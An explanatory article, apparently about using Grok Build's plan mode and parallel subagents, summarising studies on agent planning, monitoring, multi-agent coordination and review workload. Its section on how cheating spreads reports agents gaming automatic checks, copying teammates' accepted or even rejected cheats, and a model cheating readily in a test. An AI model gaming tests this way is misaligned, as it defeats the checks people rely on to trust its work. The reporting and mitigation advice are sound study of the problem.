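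Adding a plan to an ordinary loop helped only a little. With the best-performing structure built into the harness, DeepSeek-V4's score rose from 36.0 to 44.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and from 48.0 to 91.8 per cent on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. The gain was much smaller on real code, perhaps because bug fixes rarely follow a fixed pattern.

These numbers also overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers picked the best structure after seeing the results. Models made worse choices on their own. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, DeepSeek-V4 scored 58.0 per cent with the best structure and 46.0 per cent with the one it chose.

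A lighter approach is to watch the agent and step in when it gets stuck in a loop or departs from the plan. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* tests a monitor called LivePlan that does this. It ended the looping in 104 of 128 affected runs and the departures in 37 of 72. In 244 runs, an agent failed without the monitor and succeeded with it, and in all of them the monitor first stepped in during the first third of the run. A user who watches only part of a long session should probably watch the beginning.

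Fixed reminders are simpler still. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps, it broke the plan less often and solved more issues. But in the LivePlan tests, an adviser that gave new advice at regular intervals also spoiled a number of runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Repeating the approved plan therefore looks safer than commenting on everything the agent does. A Grok Build user can get some of the benefit by adding a line like this before approving the plan:

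```
After each step, reread plan.md and tell me if you need to depart from it.
```

None of these experiments included a person who read the plan and changed it. A benchmark's issue text has to contain everything the agent needs, so a user would have nothing to add. In the login example, the user knew that all the site's clients could keep a secret, which the agent couldn't have learned from the code, and this removed a step. If Plan Mode's main benefit is catching such gaps, the benchmarks don't measure it. They also don't measure the risk that users approve plans without reading them.

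### One agent or several?

The argument for using one agent is that programming involves many small decisions that programmers never write down, such as what to call things, which function checks the input, and whether an error stops the program or returns an empty result. A single agent has these decisions in its context when it starts on the next file. When two agents work at the same time, each makes its own decisions, and the two sets may not fit together even if each is reasonable.

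One argument for using several agents is that a single agent on a very large task will lose some of its earlier decisions when the harness compacts the conversation to fit the context window. Separate agents can each concentrate on one area, and they also save time. A reviewing agent that hasn't seen the coding agent's reasoning may also be less likely to accept the coding agent's mistakes.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with groups of agents on equal computing budgets. It tests 260 configurations, which combine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work. One uses a single agent, and in the other four, several agents work independently, report to a coordinator, talk to one another as equals, or report to a coordinator while also messaging each other directly. Grok Build's subagents normally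 resemble the coordinator arrangement, with the parent agent in charge, but are closer to the last one when they message each other.

No arrangement was best in every case. Whether several agents beat one depended on how well their arrangement suited the structure of the task, and a poor match did worse than a single agent. More capable models did better under all five arrangements. The benchmarks cover agents' work in general, so the study is better evidence for matching the arrangement to the task than for any particular way of dividing a programming task.

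*CooperBench* tests programming specifically, and its result is the most discouraging for parallel agents. Two agents each add a different feature to the same version of a project, and the features could conflict. In one task, one agent changes how a program handles images when it saves data, and the other adds backups to the same saving process. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features alone.

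The difference comes from dividing the work, since the single agent also had to get both features right. But the benchmark pairs features that could interfere with each other, which makes it close to a worst case for splitting work. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may coordinate better.

Worktrees would have solved only part of this problem. Two features can merge cleanly and still break the build, as in the shipping example, unless someone decides on the shared parts before the agents start.

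Anthropic's C compiler experiment supports the same conclusion, since its sixteen agents became useful only once they had separate bugs to fix. This suggests that Grok Build's parallel subagents are well suited to reading unrelated parts of a project or making the same change in many independent files. A feature that spans several connected files is probably better left to one agent.

### Is there a best number of agents?

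Fred Brooks argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because each new person increases the need for coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measures how many tokens groups of agents used to build applications. Tokens per agent fell as the group grew to about eight agents, then rose as it grew further.

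This result doesn't show that users should run eight agents, because it measures tokens per agent and users pay for the total. It is also unrelated to the limit of eight agents that many articles reported for Grok Build. If two agents use 100,000 tokens each and eight agents use 60,000 each, the larger group uses fewer tokens per agent, but the user pays for 480,000 tokens instead of 200,000. The total in the paper kept rising as agents were added, so eight agents are worth using only if they finish sooner or produce a better application, which the finding about token use can't establish.

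### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also pick up each other's bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automatic check, and some could see a record of their teammates' submissions.

When agents saw an empty record and were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 per cent did. The habit also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again when the new record held nothing to copy, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

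Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of the agents that followed cheated. When the cheat only had the label "rejected", most agents copied it, treating the rejected work as an example of how to do the task.

Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see only its neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

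Agents in Grok Build can see each other's work by sharing a directory, sending messages and reading commits from other worktrees. Nobody has tested whether cheating spreads among them, but it's a particular concern with a model that cheats as readily as Grok 4.7 did in Gray Swan's test. The experiments suggest that if a subagent has cheated, it's better to discard its changes and give the job to a new subagent that hasn't seen them. Using `/fork` on the old session would copy the cheat into the new session's context.

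### When checking takes longer than writing

If agents write code faster than people can check it, adding more agents doesn't help much. Suppose an agent needs 20 minutes for a task and a developer needs 15 minutes to review the result. Six tasks take 210 minutes if the developer starts each one only after reviewing the last. With six agents in parallel, all the code is ready after 20 minutes, and the developer finishes reviewing it after 110. Making the agents twice as fast reduces the total only to 100 minutes, because the review still takes 90. The developer can go faster only by reading less carefully or by leaving some of the checking to software.

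Software can do much of the checking when there is a reliable way to recognise a correct result. In Anthropic's experiment, the established compiler GCC provided one. Moving a project to a new version of a library may be similar if good tests already cover how the program should behave. A new feature has no such reference, so someone has to decide what it should do. An agent that writes both the feature and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

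Reviewer subagents fall somewhere in between. They are cheap to run and can catch ordinary errors, such as a step of the plan that the agent forgot. But a reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent that wrote the code may miss the same errors. The cheating results also make it risky to rely on reviewers alone.

A good plan can shorten the developer's 15 minutes of review. It shows which files should have changed and why, so any other changes in the diff are easier to spot. None of the planning studies measured review time, so this benefit is plausible but untested. Parallel agents lengthen the review because they produce several diffs at once, and the developer has to check that each one works and that they work together.
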